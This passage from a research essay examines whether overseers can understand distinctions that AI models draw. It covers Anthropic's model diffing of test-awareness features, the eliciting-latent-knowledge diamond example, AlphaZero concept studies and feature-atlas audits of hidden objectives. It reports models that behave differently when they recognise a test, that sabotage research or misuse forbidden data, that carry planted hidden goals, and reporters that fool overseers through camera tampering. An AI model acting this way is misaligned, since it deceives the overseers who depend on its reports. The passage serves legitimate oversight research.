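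An overseer can judge some behaviour by its results without having the model's concepts. A spectator who can't follow a chess engine's plan can still see that it wins. But this works only when the overseer can see the results in time and the model can't control them.

### Does the model use the distinction?

A network can contain a distinction that has no effect on its behaviour, so finding one that the overseer lacks doesn't show that the network is dangerous. Researchers can test for an effect by suppressing the distinction inside the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

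Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a check of this kind. The researchers compared snapshots of the model from different stages of training, a method called model diffing, and looked for features that had become more active on "honeypots", artificial scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. One of these features responds to fake or suspicious content. In one test, the model had a reason to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE", and it normally refused. When the researchers inhibited the feature, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the policy.

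On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, inhibiting features and directions related to recognising tests raised the number of misaligned responses from zero to between one and a few. On prompts about financial crime, the number stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40% of the sabotage prompts without any inhibition. In 1,000 samples from an earlier snapshot of the model, also without inhibition, four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. The model therefore seems to use the distinction between tests and real situations, but that distinction explains only a small part of the behaviour.

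An overseer has words for the distinction between tests and conversations, but may not notice that the model is drawing it. In one honeypot, the model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about being in a test. It deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction that separates tests from conversations. Anthropic says the intervention may instead have damaged the model's reasoning.

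A distinction that has little influence on a model's behaviour today could also gain influence with further training. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely separate evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far, but the company considers the trend worth watching closely.

### Coarse questions and the missing diamond

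Many safety questions are coarse, and coarse concepts may be enough to answer them. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI agent stole money doesn't have to follow every transfer. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem about tasks is consistent with this, since two representations can agree on a coarse task and still differ on a more detailed one.

But the overseer also needs enough evidence to answer the coarse question correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the overseer approves plans whose predicted video looks good. Plans that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera can also produce video that looks good.

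The overseer understands what it means for the diamond to be in the room, but has the same beliefs after watching the video whether or not the diamond is there. The AI's internal state presumably differs between the two cases, because the AI had to model the tampering to predict the video correctly. So the overseer's representation of the situation can be too coarse even when the overseer has all the necessary concepts, and one honest yes-or-no answer from the AI would solve the problem.

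The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore asks how to train a reporter, an added part of the network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions. The obvious approach is to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would get a perfect score on those cases. The direct translator converts the AI's internal state into human concepts, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the overseer most needs the truth.

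The diamond's location is an example of finer and coarser concepts. The AI might record what is at every (x, y, z) position, while the human concept has only a few values, such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The human value is a function g of the AI's, and the direct translator computes g. A directional measure could provide evidence that g exists but might not identify g. A probe that predicts human labels almost perfectly on held-out examples could still be a human simulator. Distinguishing it from the direct translator requires examples where people would be wrong and the researcher knows the truth by other means.

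Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter to be as simple as possible. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the AI's terms. But those definitions may grow with the AI, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the AI represents a room as physical fields, for example, counting the people in it could require reconstructing atoms, then molecules, then solid bodies. Once the definitions are large enough, the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter. Finer concepts in the AI may therefore make even coarse questions harder to answer.

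### When neither set of concepts contains the other

Incomparable concepts may be worse for oversight than strictly finer ones. A translator from the model to the overseer exists if the model's concepts are strictly finer than the overseer's, even if it is hard to find. But if the two are incomparable, the model lacks some of the overseer's concepts, and no translator can recover them from its internal state. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones.

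Chess offers some evidence that such mismatches occur. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers the accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may have lost these concepts while gaining others that people lack, in which case neither set of concepts would be finer than the other. Or they may have kept the human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

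This objection is a good reason to reword the second premise. A model can act on a distinction that the overseer can't state whenever it draws one that the overseer lacks, whether or not it also contains the overseer's concepts. Containment is good news, because it means that the overseer's questions have answers somewhere in the model. Measuring both directions is still useful, since each outcome calls for a different response:

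| Model predicts overseer | Overseer predicts model | Consequence for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | Fully | Either can describe the other's distinctions |
| Fully | Partly | The overseer misses some distinctions, but a translator for the overseer's own concepts exists |
| Partly | Partly | The overseer misses some distinctions, and some of the overseer's questions have no answer in the model |
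| Partly | Fully | The overseer can describe all of the model's distinctions, but the model may overlook one that matters |

### Comparing AlphaZero with human players

Directional measures need an activation matrix for each side, but brain recordings cover too few neurons to provide one for a human overseer. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a substitute in their chess study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They fed positions from grandmasters' games into AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, and used the resulting activations to represent human play.

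One study compared the number of independent directions that AlphaZero's internal representations span for positions from its own games and from human games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. In the layer used to choose moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. More varied positions don't seem to explain the difference, because the raw inputs from AlphaZero's games spanned slightly fewer directions (728 against 730). These counts suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but they don't show that the directions from AlphaZero's games include all the human ones.

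To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same search, and looked for a vector v that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the better and worse lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps v simple. Because v = 0 satisfies these inequalities, a solver also needs a margin or similar condition to rule it out. To reduce noise, the researchers added worse lines that branched off at later moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

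They searched in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late in training. Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- Teachability. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained on some of the examples. The researchers then tested it on the rest. They kept concepts whose examples taught it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
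- Novelty. The researchers rebuilt each vector from the k main directions of human games, and again from the k main directions of AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if the error was larger with the human directions for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

The novelty filter shows only that AlphaZero's games describe a concept better than human games do, not that people lack the concept. Grandmasters' games don't record everything they understood. And because the method runs both sets of games through AlphaZero's network, it can't detect a human concept that the network lacks. It can therefore find concepts that AlphaZero may have and people lack, but it can't determine whether AlphaZero's concepts strictly refine human ones or the two sets are incomparable.

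A network may also represent a concept without using it, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. To test for this, they amplified concept vectors.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

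| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers call the result a proof of concept because there were only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out, but the study didn't have one.

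In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces are familiar ideas, but the grandmasters found AlphaZero's ways of combining such ideas surprising. The researchers could describe the concept behind AlphaZero's play here only roughly.

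This is fairly good evidence that a network can act on patterns the best human judges miss. It is less clear that the grandmasters lacked the concept itself, because AlphaZero also calculates far more continuations than a person can, and a grandmaster may know an idea but not see that it works in a particular position.

The study also shows that an overseer's concepts can grow, which weakens the first premise. But the researchers selected concepts because they were teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Christiano and colleagues doubt that teaching can keep up in general. Training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it to people, so people's understanding could fall further behind as models improve.

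### Would capable models converge on the same concepts?

Another reply to the argument is that capable minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, so a large gap between overseer and model is unlikely. A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell gives a precise condition under which the overseer's concept must be available in the AI's model. The theorem treats concepts as hidden variables, called latents. It assumes that the overseer and the AI agree on how to divide the data into two observations, X₁ and X₂, and on the probabilities of both. It also assumes that each one's latent mediates between the observations, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. If each observation alone also determines the overseer's latent, that latent is "natural", and the AI's latent must determine it.

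To prove the guarantee, we write Alice's latent as both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), which is possible because each observation determines it. The two expressions are equal with probability one in Alice's model, and therefore in Bob's, because the models agree about the observations. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two variables that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. Alice's latent therefore has one value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's latent.

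No other latent has this guarantee, because Bob could use either observation as his latent, so each must determine Alice's.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Let ε₁ be the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once Bob's latent is known, and let ε₂ be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observation leaves. Then

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

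Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for their coin example, in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If Alice's variable is the majority result in the first batch, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The batches are exactly independent given Bob's latent, the bias, so ε₁ = 0. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits.

By the theorem, if the overseer's concept is natural, any AI that satisfies the assumptions has a latent that determines that concept. The AI's latent can still be strictly finer, because the theorem doesn't rule out further distinctions. Guaranteeing that the overseer has the AI's concepts would require the AI's latents to be natural too.

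The assumptions are also strong. A more capable AI presumably predicts better than its overseer, so the two will assign different probabilities to many observations. They need to agree only on the probabilities for X₁ and X₂, which is more plausible for everyday objects than for, say, unfamiliar chemistry. And many concepts are not natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either one. Two exam results, for example, may both depend on a student's ability, but neither result determines it.

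Even when the guarantee holds, the concept may be hard to read. Bob can satisfy the theorem by memorising X₁ without extracting Alice's concept, because X₁ determines the concept in the way that raw pixels determine whether a photograph contains a dog. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agents would still have to work out which words correspond to which latents.

### Convergence and shared human data

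The more common argument for convergence is empirical. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, that networks contain many concepts people recognise, and that researchers can merge parts of different networks. This suggests that different learners often divide up the world in similar ways.

However, much of the agreement between AI models could come from shared human data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras to record the light that human eyes can see. A vision model and a language model may therefore agree about cars because both learned from human records of cars, not because every intelligent system would need the same concept. A model trained on quantum simulations or maps of distant galaxies might develop quite different concepts. If this explanation is right, agreement could weaken as developers rely less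 on human data.

A network can develop human-like concepts without human data. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. A method that needed no labels also found several factors that people could interpret.

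But AlphaZero and human players learn the same small, fixed game, so their concepts are more likely to match than those of two systems that learn about the whole world. Probes for known concepts also can't find concepts that people lack, and the study with grandmasters suggests that AlphaZero has some of those too.

Convergence among AI models wouldn't necessarily help a human overseer. Two very capable models could agree closely on distinctions that no person draws. And if all models are moving towards the same concepts, a less capable model that serves as overseer may be further behind. It is also unclear from existing measurements how close the agreement gets. In a comparison by You and colleagues, the trend towards agreement flattened as the tolerance shrank, so models may converge on broad similarities while differing in the fine distinctions that matter for oversight.

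### Comparing models in audits

Developers already compare models' internals during safety audits, although not to test for strict refinement. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit compared two snapshots from the same training run, which makes their features easier to match. Another Anthropic system card lists unsupervised model diffing among its methods. After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic recommended that white-box audits, which examine a model's internal states, become a standard part of safety testing before release.

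Comparing snapshots shows what changed during training, but an outside auditor often wants to know how a new model differs from other companies' models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose doing this with a reusable dictionary of features. The method has three steps:

1. Train one crosscoder on a panel of models that researchers have already studied, and interpret its features. This is the atlas.
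2. Give the same text to the panel and the new model, and fit a linear map from the atlas features to the new model's activations.
3. Subtract this prediction from the real activations and train a separate SAE on what remains.

The final step produces a list of candidate features that the panel doesn't cover. A dedicated feature crosscoder also sets aside entries for features that only one model has, but it must be retrained for every new pair of models, whereas the atlas stays the same.

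Wu and Che tested the method on Mistral and Qwen models with about seven billion parameters, each time using an atlas of 65,536 features built from four other models. They gave each model a hidden objective, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. The SAE trained on the remainder ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six runs. On Mistral, an ordinary SAE ranked its best matching feature 12th, and a crosscoder trained on two models ranked its best ninth. Suppressing the top-ranked features cut the rate at which the models pursued their hidden objectives from 100% to zero, but it could also make their answers generic.

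The researchers also found a difference that nobody had planted. The atlas of other models did not reconstruct a group of Qwen's features related to emergency powers, media suspensions, and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced Qwen's refusal rate on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and left its answers to 100 unrelated prompts essentially unchanged.

Leaving Qwen out of the panel raised the share of its variance that the atlas left unexplained from 53% to 73%. Leaving Mistral out raised its share slightly more, from 35% to 59%, so variance alone doesn't suggest that Qwen is unusual. Stronger evidence comes from replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction, which distorted Qwen's next-word predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was outside the panel as when it was inside.

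A large remainder can also have causes other than new concepts. The atlas reconstructs even its own panel imperfectly, and a linear map misses concepts that the new model encodes non-linearly. Conversely, Wu and Che warn that anything shared by the whole panel will look normal. If every model in the panel had learned to deceive its users in the same way, the features responsible would look ordinary.

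An auditor could adapt an atlas for oversight by building its panel from the models that will act as overseers. A new model's remainder would then contain distinctions that the overseers might lack. To estimate how much of the remainder arises only because the new model is outside the panel, the auditor could leave out each overseer in turn and measure its remainder against the rest. This method would test only whether the overseers' features can reconstruct the new model. Showing that the new model is strictly finer would also require predicting each overseer's concepts from the new model's activations.
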